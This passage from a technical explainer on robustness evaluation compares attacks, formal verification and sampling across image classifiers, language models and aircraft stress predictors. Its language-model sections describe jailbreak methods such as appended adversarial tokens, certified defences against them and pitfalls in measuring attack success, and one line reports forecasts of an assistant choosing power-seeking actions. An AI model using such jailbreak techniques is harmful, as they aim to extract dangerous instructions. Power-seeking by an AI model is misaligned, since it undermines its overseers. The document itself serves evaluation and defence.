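Verifying a pattern covers far more real images than verifying neighbourhoods does, but it gives less protection against an attacker, because a counterexample can break the pattern, as one in the paper does. The system would have to check every input against the pattern and find another way to handle legitimate images that don't follow it. The patterns also come from the network under examination, so a proof may confirm the network's mistakes. One test image follows the verified pattern for 1 although its official label is 7.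 Geng and colleagues present this as an imperfect label. They may be right, but a person has to look at the image to decide.

A proof can avoid relying on chosen example inputs when a network has only a few input variables with a clear physical meaning. VNN-COMP's cersyve benchmark has nine control tasks, each with two to six numbers describing the state of the system. The verifier has to prove a safety property for every state within fixed bounds.

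### Distance is a poor guide to which changes matter

Goodfellow and Papernot also objected to the shape of the neighbourhoods. Researchers use small distance limits because people agree that every image within them should have the same label. But the full set of images that should have that label is presumably larger and much less regular in shape.

A proof of robustness within a useful ℓ∞ distance limit can't cover a handwritten digit moved one pixel to the right, although any person would read the digit the same way. The move may turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white, which is an ℓ∞ distance of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. An all-black picture and an all-white one are also a distance of 1 apart, so a limit large enough to include the shifted digit would be too large to be useful.

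One alternative is to describe the physical cause of the change. The MetaRoom benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a detailed three-dimensional scan of indoor scenes to work out how a picture changes when the camera moves or turns. The input is a single number, such as the distance the camera moves. But the limits on this motion are extremely small, and Kaulen and colleagues give examples of 0.01 millimetres for movement and 0.00025 degrees for rotation.

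The competition also simplifies the problem by recording the lowest and highest value each pixel takes during the movement. The verifier must then cover every combination of values within these ranges, including many pictures that no camera position would produce. A network could therefore fail this test even if it correctly classifies every view the camera can produce.

Another benchmark uses a generative model, a network that takes an MNIST digit and a short list of numbers and draws the digit with a different slant. The verifier analyses the generator and the classifier as one network, and tries to prove that the label stays the same for every list of numbers within some distance of a typical one. The distance limit applies to the kind of slant instead of to the pixels, which makes much more sense. But the proof covers only the pictures this generator can draw, so if it draws slanted digits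 badly, the proof may not apply to real ones.

Like proofs, attacks start from chosen inputs and cover only the kinds of change that somebody has thought of. But they adapt to new kinds of change much more easily, because an attacker only needs to produce the changed picture and look at the label. A verifier needs a mathematical description of the whole set of changed pictures, in a form that it can bound. With a scan like MetaRoom's, a tester could produce the view from a camera ten centimetres away as easily as from one a hundredth of a millimetre away. For fog or a dirty lens, the tester could take photographs.

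Goodfellow and Papernot expected that methods close to testing might provide partial verification where full proofs were too difficult. They gave the example of fuzzing, in which security engineers run a program on huge numbers of unusual inputs. Fuzzing can cover a wide range of conditions, but it shows how the program behaves only on the inputs tried. A tester who checks a thousand camera positions along a ten-centimetre path leaves gaps of about a tenth of a millimetre, and the model's label could still change within any of them.

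## Can either measurement be made on language models?

A language model replies to a text, called a prompt, by writing one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a score for every possible next token. Researchers can attack the model and estimate how often it fails. They can also prove some of its properties, but so far the proofs mostly cover classifiers that screen prompts, or one narrow property of the output.

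### What changes when inputs and outputs are text

ε has no direct counterpart in text, because a pixel value can rise by 1/255 but no word is partway between "cat" and "dog". One can count changed characters or tokens instead, but the count is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Adding the single token "not" reverses a sentence's meaning, while a paraphrase can keep the meaning even if every token is different.

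Attackers also have less reason to keep their changes small. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* that someone trying to get forbidden instructions from a model doesn't need the prompt to look normal. In such an attack, called a jailbreak, the added text may be nonsense and may be longer than the request itself.

The output is also harder to compare. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which is about tampering with training data, contrasts two small changes. Replacing "2.2g" with "2.3g" can matter a great deal, while opening a reply with "To" instead of "You" may not affect whether it is harmful. Each token also affects the probabilities of all later tokens, so a trivial early change can lead to a very different text.

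Something has to judge whether a language model's output has changed in a way that matters. The judge may be a person, a list of refusal phrases or another model. Once it has given each reply a label such as "harmful" or "harmless", a change of label counts as a flip, but the results depend on the judge. Most models also pick each token partly at random, to a degree set by a number called the temperature, so the label can flip even when the prompt hasn't changed.

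### Proofs about words and embeddings

One way to define a perturbation set for text is to list acceptable synonyms for each word. A 20-word sentence with four synonyms per word has 5²⁰ versions, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can cover them all at once because a network first turns each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The verifier encloses the embeddings of each word and its synonyms in a box, then passes the boxes through the network as it would pass ranges of pixel values. The proof covers only the listed swaps, not paraphrases that reorder the sentence.

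The safeNLP benchmark in VNN-COMP uses a sample of rewordings instead of a synonym list. According to Ladner and colleagues, its proposers built it from two collections of sentences, one about users asking whether they are talking to a robot and one about medical queries. For each sentence in the class they wanted to protect, they took these steps.

1. Produce versions with the same meaning by altering characters and words, and by having a language model rephrase the sentence.
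2. Turn each version into a single embedding of 30 numbers, using a model called Sentence-BERT.
3. Find the smallest box that contains all of these embeddings.
4. Ask the verifier to prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box.

The classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs. In 2026, α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 properties in this benchmark, finding counterexamples to 662 of them.

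A proof about the box is only a partial guarantee about the sentence. The verifier analyses only the small classifier and takes the output of Sentence-BERT, a far larger network, as given. If a user words the question in a way that the proposers' sample missed, its embedding may lie outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply. The box may also contain the embedding of a sentence that means something else, in which case the proof guarantees the wrong label for that sentence.

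The counterexamples are also hard to interpret. A box in 30 dimensions has about a billion corners, and far fewer sentences determined its size, so most of the box probably corresponds to no sentence anyone would write. A person can confirm a mistake on an image by looking at it, but a point in embedding space may have no corresponding text to read. The 662 counterexamples therefore can't be counted as 662 sentences that fool the classifier.

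### Certificates from many copies of a prompt

Kumar and colleagues prove a result about the text itself rather than its embeddings. Their method, erase-and-check, needs a filter that labels prompts harmful or safe. The simplest version is designed for attacks that add at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request.

1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Delete the last token and run the filter again, repeating until d tokens are gone.
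3. Reject the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions.

If the attacker added d tokens or fewer, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The procedure therefore rejects the altered prompt whenever the filter flags the original. This argument doesn't depend on how the filter works or how the attacker chose the tokens.

It also makes the certified accuracy easy to measure, because this equals the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. That accuracy was 92% on 520 requests with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task.

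A filter that flagged everything would also score 100%, so the method has to be judged on safe prompts too, where every extra version checked adds another chance of a false alarm. When erasing up to 20 tokens from the end, the method accepted 97% of safe prompts using Llama 2 and 98% using DistilBERT.

The cost depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a 30-token prompt with d = 20, the filter has to check 21 versions if the additions are all at the end, and 411 if they form one block anywhere in the prompt. If they can be scattered, there are about a billion. Kumar and colleagues measured these averages for safe prompts with the DistilBERT filter:

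| Where the attacker may add tokens | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts accepted | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block anywhere | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 seconds |
| Scattered | 2 | 100% | 0.32 seconds |
| Scattered | 4 | 100% | 4.59 seconds |
| Scattered | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 seconds |

A faster version for additions at the end checks only a random sample of the shortened prompts. With a 30% sample, it detected more than 90% of the attacked requests in under 0.03 seconds each, but that rate was measured against one attack and is not certified.

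The main weakness of erase-and-check is its threat model. Its certificate covers tokens added to a harmful request but not rewording, which seems at least as realistic an attack as inserting scattered tokens. The filter may not recognize a reworded request as harmful, even if it recognizes the original.

#### Randomized copies

Other certificates adapt randomized smoothing by replacing or hiding random tokens instead of adding Gaussian noise. They can cover substitutions as well as additions, but the radii are small. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) certified a smoothed harm detector based on GPT-4o against changes to an average of 2.02 tokens. The average was 6.41 tokens for a detector based on Llama-3-8B when only a region at the end of the prompt could change.

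Attacks made randomized defences look much more robust than the certificates did. When Chen and colleagues attacked three of them with 20-token suffixes, the models still refused 62% to 88% of harmful requests. The researchers don't believe these figures, because 20 tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean. They suspect that the randomness makes successful attacks harder to find, much as masked gradients do for images. The true robustness is probably far lower than the attacks suggest, and the certificates are too weak to show how much lower.

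Some prompt certificates also rest on assumptions about the attack. SmoothLLM, an early defence of this type, randomly alters characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the replies. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds, because the success rate of real attacks declines gradually instead of dropping to zero. It uses a weaker assumption, that a jailbreak with at least k changed characters fails with probability at least 1 − ε (here ε is a probability, not a distance). But the researchers used known attacks to estimate how the success rate declines, so a new attack that tolerates more changes could violate the assumption and invalidate the guarantee.

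*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that keeps a prompt's fixed instructions intact, randomly removes parts of the rest, and trains the model to cope with the gaps. On Llama-3, the success rate of gradient-based attacks fell from 84.2% to 1.2%, and the model kept 94.1% of its usefulness on harmless prompts, compared with 74.3% for defences that alter characters. The method provides a certificate for a limited number of changed tokens, but the 1.2% is a test result, and a better attack could raise it.

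### Bounding what the model writes

One can also limit what the model may produce, rather than how a prompt may change. In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) consider models with a narrow job, such as customer support. Their method, VALID, gives an upper bound on the probability that the model produces text outside its domain, even under adversarial prompts. It doesn't need a distance between prompts, but it suits only applications with a definable domain, which a general-purpose assistant lacks.

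*BEAVER* (2025) calculates bounds on the probability that a model's output satisfies a rule, for example that a computer command is safe to run. A language model assigns an exact probability to every text it could write, so these probabilities can be added up. The lower bound starts at 0 and the upper bound at 1. Each output found to satisfy the rule raises the lower bound by its probability, and each one found to break it reduces the upper bound. In the paper's toy example, the verifier finds three acceptable commands with probabilities of 0.30, 0.18 and 0.10, so the probability that the model satisfies the rule is between 0.58 and 1.

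These bounds are valid no matter when the calculation stops, and they have no sampling error. But they apply to only one prompt at a time, and listing complete outputs works best when the outputs are short. If a model writes a 200-token answer and gives each token a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of less than one in a billion. A verifier that added up the probabilities of such answers one by one would make almost no progress.

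### Estimating outputs too rare to sample

Sampling, the obvious method, fails to estimate how often a model produces a bad output when that output is very rare. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested alternatives on three small models with one, two and four layers. They drew random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of Spanish words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often a particular token would get the highest score. The chosen tokens had probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The researchers found the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion prompts per distribution, but allowed each method only 65,536 runs.

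Their most successful methods use importance sampling. Suppose p is the original distribution of prompts and q is another distribution that favors prompts likely to trigger the output. Then

probability under p = average over prompts x drawn from q of [ 1(x triggers the output) · p(x)/q(x) ]

where 1(·) is 1 if the output occurs and 0 otherwise. For example, if a tenth of the prompts from q trigger the output, and each of them is 100,000 times likelier under q than under p, the estimate is 0.1/100,000, or one in a million. A thousand draws from q would include about 100 hits, while a thousand draws from p would almost certainly include none.

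Importance sampling still has to find prompts that trigger the output, which can be infeasible even when the output's probability is easy to estimate. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash function. Nobody could find an input that produces a chosen output, but one could estimate the probability by treating the output as random.

They therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal values. This method splits the values from each run into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from every run with the second part from every other run, turning 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion artificial ones. It did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. The method assumes the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

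The ranking of these methods depends on how one scores their errors. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton used the loss

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An estimate ten times too low has a loss of about 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4. An estimate of zero has an infinite loss, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that nobody would have the true probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it had found no prompt that triggered them, and the extrapolation method's estimates tended to be too high.

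Parulekar and Liu applied multi-level splitting to the models' internal values, which, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. When they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, their method beat the older extrapolation method on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, the older method won because it tended to overestimate. Someone who wants to avoid missing a dangerous failure might reasonably prefer the older method.

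All of these experiments concern a single token from a small model. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) applies importance sampling to complete replies. It draws replies from an altered model that produces harmful text more often, then reweights them to estimate how often the original would do so. Parulekar and Liu report that this needs far fewer samples than plain sampling, though it estimates the risk for only one prompt at a time.

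### From a small test to a large deployment

A failure that is rare in testing can become almost certain in use. Suppose each reply has a one in 100,000 chance of being harmful. A test of 1,000 replies has about a 1% chance of including a harmful one, but a deployment that produces a million replies has a 99.995% chance of including at least one.

Some prompts are much riskier than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the riskiest prompts in a small test to predict how risky the worst prompt in a much larger set will be. For a test of 1,000 prompts, the method works as follows.

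1. For each prompt, estimate the probability p that the model's reply shows the unwanted behaviour. One can sample many replies, or read off the model's probability of writing a particular harmful text.
2. Convert each probability to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and, for each, note the share of prompts that score at least as high. These shares run from 1 in 1,000 to 10 in 1,000.
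4. Fit a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that share.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n, where n is the number of prompts expected in use, and convert the score back to a probability.

Suppose the tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts has p = 0.0001, the riskiest has p = 0.01, and the top ten scores lie on a line. Going from 1 in 100 prompts to 1 in 1,000 halves −ln p, so if the line continues, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves it again. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would have a probability of about 0.1, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 0.32.

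The straight line comes from extreme value theory, and as with the CLEVER score, the result is an extrapolation and not a bound.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They generated 100,000 prompts per substance, used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the actual values. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all of the scores had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. The original method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

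An error of a factor of 50 is less serious than it sounds, because these were probabilities of one exact sentence, which can be extremely small. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole replies and looked for a telling keyword. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). The method also predicted how often an assistant with an unusual set of instructions would choose actions such as seeking power, though only in multiple-choice questions.

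The forecasts assume that future prompts resemble the test prompts, so they don't cover an attacker who studies the model and adapts. They also depend heavily on which ten prompts happen to score highest. Jones and colleagues checked the forecasts on sets at most 1,000 times larger than the test, because finding the true answer for billions of prompts would cost too much. A company whose users send billions of prompts would have to rely on the forecasts well beyond the range where anyone has tested them.

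### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Defences for language models have often passed a fixed set of attacks and then failed against attacks adapted to them. Chen and colleagues found that none of the four non-random defences they tested still refused more than 2% of harmful requests under an adapted attack. The published figures are hard to compare beyond this general pattern.

The usual figure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a harmful reply. A request usually counts as a success if any attempt works, so an attack that makes more attempts has an advantage. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported 89% for its own attack and 31% for an older one. The 89% came from the best of 392 replies to each request, while the older attack got a single reply. If each reply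 has an independent 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful 98% of the time.

Chouldechova and colleagues also gave a Llama 2 model 160 plain requests from another study, 50 times each, using a setting that made its replies unusually random. Without any attack, at least one reply counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 attacks in the original study had achieved 88% on that model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but it suggests that much of an attack's apparent strength can come from repeated attempts.

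*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reversed the ranking of two attacks by changing how many replies each could use per request. The first attack scored 64% with up to 25 replies, and the second scored 32% with one. When both could use up to five, the first scored 16% and the second 66%. The change also gave the first attack fewer separate starting points, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

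The choice of requests also affects the result. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 160-request collection includes questions a model could answer without breaking any reasonable policy, such as how adult website subscriptions work. Of the ten requests about political activities, they considered one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two harmless. A model that answers such questions looks unsafe on this test even if it refuses every dangerous request.

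#### What the judge adds

Judges can disagree widely about how often an attack succeeds. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three small models and scored the replies in three ways. One attack succeeded in 96.0% of cases according to a check for refusal phrases, 62.7% according to a trained classifier, and 2.7% according to a language model that assessed whether the reply was specific and convincing. It ranked first of the eight under the first two judges and last under the third. When the researchers read 50 of its replies from one model, they found that 31 merely restated the request, neither refusing nor helping.

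The trained classifier found no successes for another attack, while the language model found a success rate of 37.3%, so the judges differ in more than how strict they are.

Even a judge that is equally accurate on two models can make one look safer. If α is the true success rate with one reply per request, then on average

measured rate = (share of true successes the judge catches) · α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) · (1 − α).

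Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true success rate of 50% and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge correctly identifies 76% of the first model's successes and wrongly counts 16% of its failures as successes, while the rates for the second model are 90% and 30%.

Such errors become more likely with more attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies, and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 100 harmless replies 63% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model 50 unaltered harmful requests, 100 times each. The refusal-phrase check counted a success for every request, the classifier for 80% of them and the language model for 50%. One of the researchers read the replies and, without formal criteria, put the figure at about 42%.

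For an image classifier, one successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that image, so accuracy under attack can never fall below robust accuracy. This does not hold when an imperfect judge scores a language model's replies, because the judge may count harmless replies as successes. The measured success rate can then be too high as well as too low, and it is a lower bound on the true rate only if someone reads the counted successes and confirms them.

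## Which measurement suits which decision, and how are they combined?

An engineer looking for faults needs examples of failure, while an official deciding whether to approve part of an aircraft needs evidence that failures are absent or very rare. Attacks produce failures cheaply, but only a verifier can rule them out, and neither measures how often they happen by chance. The methods also differ in what they need from the user:

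| Method | What a result establishes | Cost per input | Models it suits | Access needed | Changes it can cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | A flip proves the input is not robust; a failure proves nothing | Hundreds to thousands of runs of the model | Any size | Weights for gradient attacks, otherwise queries | Any change the tester can produce |
| Incomplete verifier | A proof covers every allowed change; anything else is no answer | About two runs for interval bounds, more for CROWN | Large ones, but bounds are often too loose without certified training | Architecture and weights | Any set with a suitable mathematical description |
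| Complete verifier | A proof or a counterexample, unless time runs out | Under a second to many hours | Small ones, or ones trained to be easy to verify | Architecture and weights | Any set with a suitable mathematical description |
| Random sampling | An upper limit on the flip probability, at a stated confidence | About 10,000 runs for a limit of 0.03% | Any size | Queries | Any change the tester can draw at random |

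The choice of measurement often depends on how much access the evaluator has to the model. Someone who can only send prompts to a company's language model can't verify it and has to rely on black-box attacks and sampling.

### Matching the measurement to the decision

Attacks are well suited to development because each success gives developers an input they can examine, add to the training data or keep for testing later versions. A failed attack is only weak evidence that the model's output is hard to change, but running one takes little effort.

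Comparing defences takes more care, because each one needs an attack adapted to it. Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, an international standard on the robustness of neural networks, adds three conditions for an accurate comparison (ISO, 2023). The networks must perform the same task, and the robustness criterion must cover the same domain of inputs and prove the same objective.

Using the same test images also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 1,000 images, 30 survive the attacks only under defence A and 10 survive only under defence B, so A leads by two percentage points. If each defence had been tested on its own random sample and kept about 45% accuracy, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 4.4 points, and the lead could easily be due to chance. When both are tested on the same images, only the 40 on which they differ affect the comparison, and the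 margin is about 1.2 points. This margin accounts for the choice of images, but not for a weak attack or random variation between training runs.

Setting a limit on random disturbance requires a probability estimate. An operator who wants to know how much sensor noise a camera system can tolerate should choose the noise distribution and the highest acceptable failure rate before measuring. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 draws without a flip, or about 47,000 if the plan allows one flip. Each draw should use a new image if enough are available, because 30,000 draws around one image provide no evidence about the others. Repeating the test at several noise levels shows roughly how much noise the system can tolerate.

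For a small safety-critical component, a complete verifier can be worth the effort, especially if the component has few inputs and each has a physical meaning. ISO gives the example of aircraft collision avoidance, where one can define the valid range of every input and so state a property that covers all of them. MathWorks describes a method from Collins Aerospace, an aviation supplier, for dividing a small input space into regions and trying to prove that the network's error stays below a threshold throughout each one.

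This works only when there are few inputs, and the proof has to allow for rounding on the hardware that will run the component.

### The usual order of work

Most evaluations need more than one of these methods, and the faster ones can reduce the work left for the slower ones. A typical evaluation at a fixed ε goes as follows.

1. Run the model on the unaltered inputs, and count every misclassified one as not robust.
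2. Attack the rest.
3. Run an incomplete verifier on the inputs that survive.
4. Run a complete verifier, with a time limit, on those that still have no proof.
5. Estimate the flip probability for any input on which the verifier gives no answer.

Suppose an attack takes time a per input and succeeds on a share s of inputs, while a complete verifier takes time v per input. Running the attack first, and the verifier only on inputs where the attack fails, takes a + (1 − s)·v per input on average instead of v, so it saves time whenever a is less than s·v. The saving shrinks as models become more robust, because the attack succeeds on fewer inputs.

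The same reasoning applies to a series of verifiers. *Cascading Robustness Verification* describes an MNIST experiment that ran a fast verifier based on linear programs first, then a slower one with a tighter relaxation on only the inputs the first had not certified. The series took 72 minutes, compared with 156 minutes for the slow verifier alone. Certified accuracy rose from 22% to 36% because the slow verifier often failed to converge on inputs that the fast one could certify. The results can be combined because one sound proof is enough to certify an input.

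Khedher, Awadid and colleagues proposed a different order for industry in *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (2024). Their pipeline starts with formal verification, uses attacks if verification is infeasible, and adds defences or adversarial training if the attacks succeed. They did not test it on any model and left its industrial use to future work.

In their discussion of testing, Khedher and colleagues recommend starting with attacks when verification takes too long, because a network that attacks can break needs better training before anyone tries to prove it robust. This seems like good advice for any network on which attacks take less computation than proofs.

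A more serious problem is that the pipeline's list of defences includes gradient masking. A developer could follow the pipeline, hide the gradients, repeat the gradient-based attacks and wrongly conclude that the model had improved.

Khedher and colleagues also suggest using white-box attacks inside the company and black-box attacks to imitate an outsider before release. A black-box test is a useful addition but a weak basis for release on its own, since an outsider may later obtain the weights or train a similar model and develop attacks on it.

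### Airbus's stress predictors

Airbus engineers have used the attack-first order on surrogate networks, which replace a slow physical simulation and predict the stress in part of an aircraft's structure from the loads on it. The aim is to base maintenance on what each aircraft has been through instead of on cautious assumptions about the whole fleet. In *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024) tested research prototypes with 216 inputs, two hidden layers of 165 ReLUs and 81 outputs.

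These networks output numbers instead of labels, so the engineers measured whether the outputs stayed stable rather than whether a label changed. They let each load vary by up to 5% of its value. For an input to count as stable, all 81 predicted stresses had to stay within set limits. A stress with a size above 10 (on the network's normalized scale) could change by at most 5%, and a smaller one by at most 1.

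The engineers ran PGD for 20 steps, then CROWN, then a mixed-integer solver with a limit of 300 seconds per input. They compared this sequence with shorter ones on 1,000 test points, using one network trained for two passes through the data (epochs) and another trained for 500:

| | 2 epochs | 500 epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples from PGD | 442 | 448 |
| Proofs from CROWN | 554 | 529 |
| Proofs from the exact solver | 4 | 23 |
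| Counterexamples from the exact solver | 0 | 0 |
| Time for the whole sequence | 16.6 s | 320 s |
| Time without CROWN | 19.8 s | 580 s |
| Time without PGD | 267 s | 827 s |
| Time for the exact solver alone | 267 s | 1,091 s |

The sequence settled every point, about 16 times faster than the exact solver alone on the first network and 3.4 times faster on the second. PGD found a counterexample for every unstable point, so its result was exactly right. This is encouraging, but these are small networks with ordinary training, and attacks may do worse elsewhere.

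For the 500-epoch network, the formula above predicts that PGD followed by the exact solver would take 614 seconds, close to the actual 580. For the 2-epoch network, it predicts 160 seconds, but the actual time was 20. The formula assumes that every input takes the solver equally long, but on this network the solver spent nearly all its time searching for counterexamples that PGD could find much faster. The solver's preliminary bounds had already verified all but four of the stable points.

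The order of the first two steps hardly mattered. CROWN took 3.4 seconds on all 1,000 points of the 500-epoch network and PGD took 11.5, so running CROWN first would probably have saved about five seconds. The main saving came from leaving only 23 points for the exact solver, which took 307 of the 320 seconds.

About 45% of the points were unstable, and more training did not help. *Robustness Verification* (Ducoffe, 2024) reports that roughly 40% of the outputs caused the problems, while most were naturally robust. The team then trained separate single-output networks for five of the problematic outputs, using a verifier's bounds in the training loss. Attacks succeeded 5–10% less often on these networks than on the earlier models.

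An unstable point does not always mean the network is wrong. Suppose the true stress is the difference between two loads of 100 and 80, which is 20. If the first load rises by 5% and the second falls by 5%, the stress becomes 105 − 76 = 29, an increase of 45%. Even a perfect network would fail the test at that point. Ducoffe and colleagues describe their requirement as deliberately conservative and still under refinement.

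Passing also doesn't show that a prediction is right, because a network that always predicted the same stress would be perfectly stable but useless. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore asks developers of surrogates to establish how accurate the original simulation is and to document the uncertainty added by replacing it.

### A worked report on 1,000 images

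Real classifiers often leave a group of inputs that no method settles. Suppose a team tests one on 1,000 randomly chosen images at a fixed ε and gets these results:

| Outcome | Images |
|---|---|
| Wrong label without any change | 100 |
| Correct at first, but an attack flips the label | 420 |
| Survives the attacks, but the verifier finds a counterexample | 20 |
| Proved robust | 310 |
| Verifier runs out of time | 150 |

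At least 310 images are robust, and at most 460 are, because any of the 150 unsettled images might be. Robust accuracy on this set therefore lies between 31.0%, the certified accuracy, and 46.0%. Accuracy under attack alone would have given an upper bound of 48.0%, which the verifier's 20 counterexamples lower by two percentage points.

These figures count the 100 misclassified images as failures. Dividing by the 900 originally correct images instead would give a range of 34.4% to 51.1% for the same model, so a report must state which total it uses.

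A claim about other images from the same source also has to include the sampling error. For a share p of n random images, the 95% margin is about 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n). This margin is 2.9 percentage points for the lower bound and 3.1 for the upper one, which widens the range to roughly 28% to 49%. The wider range doesn't apply to images from a different camera or country.

Testing more images would reduce the sampling error but not the 15-point gap, which comes from the verifier. Closing that gap takes a tighter verifier, a better attack or more computing time. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, the 150 unfinished runs alone would use about 42 hours.

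Sampling can add some information about those 150 images. If the team tests 10,000 random changes to each, any flip it finds is a counterexample and lowers the upper bound. If it finds none for an image chosen in advance, it can say with 95% confidence that the image's flip probability is below 0.03%. To claim this for all 150 images at once, it should allow each only a 1 in 3,000 chance of error, which raises the limit to 0.08%. Images without a flip remain unsettled and don't count towards the 31.0%.

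For a reader to interpret or repeat such an evaluation, the report must state:

- the exact version of the model, including any processing of inputs before they reach it, and the hardware, software and numerical precision used to run it
- the perturbation set, with its distance measure and ε, and what the attacker knows
- how the team chose the test images, how many there are, and whether originally misclassified ones count as failures
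- every attack, with its settings and number of restarts, and whether anyone adapted it to the model's defences
- the verifier's version, its time limit, and whether its proofs allow for rounding
- the number of images in each outcome, including those without an answer
- for any flip probability, the distribution of changes, the number of draws and the confidence level
- any pass mark, and whether the team chose it before seeing the results

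The count of unanswered cases is probably the easiest of these to leave out, and without it a model can look fragile when the verifier is merely slow.

### What standards and regulators ask for

The ISO/IEC 24029 standard treats formal and statistical methods as complementary. Part 1, a technical report by ISO (2021), surveys existing ways to assess robustness. Part 2 covers formal methods, which are expected to end in a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. A user who claims that a network is stable must specify at least the domain of inputs, the range of outputs and the property to prove. The claim has to hold throughout that domain, not just on a test set.

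Part 3, on statistical methods, is still a draft, so the final text may differ from the version that ISO (2025) circulated for comment in December 2025. In June 2026, ISO listed it as having reached the close of voting. Under the December draft, organizations must document the intended domain of use and set their thresholds before the assessment. They must evaluate meaningful combinations of disturbances and check robustness regularly once the system is in use. If the system moves to different hardware or software, they should test whether the change in arithmetic has affected its robustness.

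The draft states plainly that estimates of failure probability are not sound in the way a proof can be, but some of its technical advice is weak. It includes the single-step fast gradient sign method among its ways to measure resistance to attack, but does not warn against using that method alone. It also suggests that confident, low-entropy predictions indicate greater robustness, but multiplying all the scores by 100 raises confidence without changing robustness.

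Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to adversarial examples, among other attacks. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of robustness against which the provider tested the system. The Act doesn't set an ε or a minimum robust accuracy, or require formal proofs, so providers have to justify their choice of evidence.

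These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for some high-risk systems and August 2027 for others, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They are now due to start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate.

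Article 108 of the Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and EASA is translating the requirements for high-risk systems into aviation rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a new draft of its guidance, which extends to systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It took comments on the draft until 12 August.

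EASA and Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings in airborne equipment. Their joint report, *IPC Project ForMuLA* (April 2023), concluded that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust, and that it behaves as intended. It deliberately recommended no particular tool, and found that the tools needed further development before they could handle models with many inputs. The industry's own standard for certifying machine learning on aircraft, ED-324/ARP6983, was also unfinished when Kirov described it in *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* in 2026.

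In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that the effort spent on evidence should be proportionate to the safety risk and to how heavily people rely on the system. A tool may need no formal approval if someone fully and independently checks everything it produces. By that principle, a stress predictor would need much less evidence if engineers compared every result with the original simulation than if it decided by itself when an aircraft goes in for maintenance.
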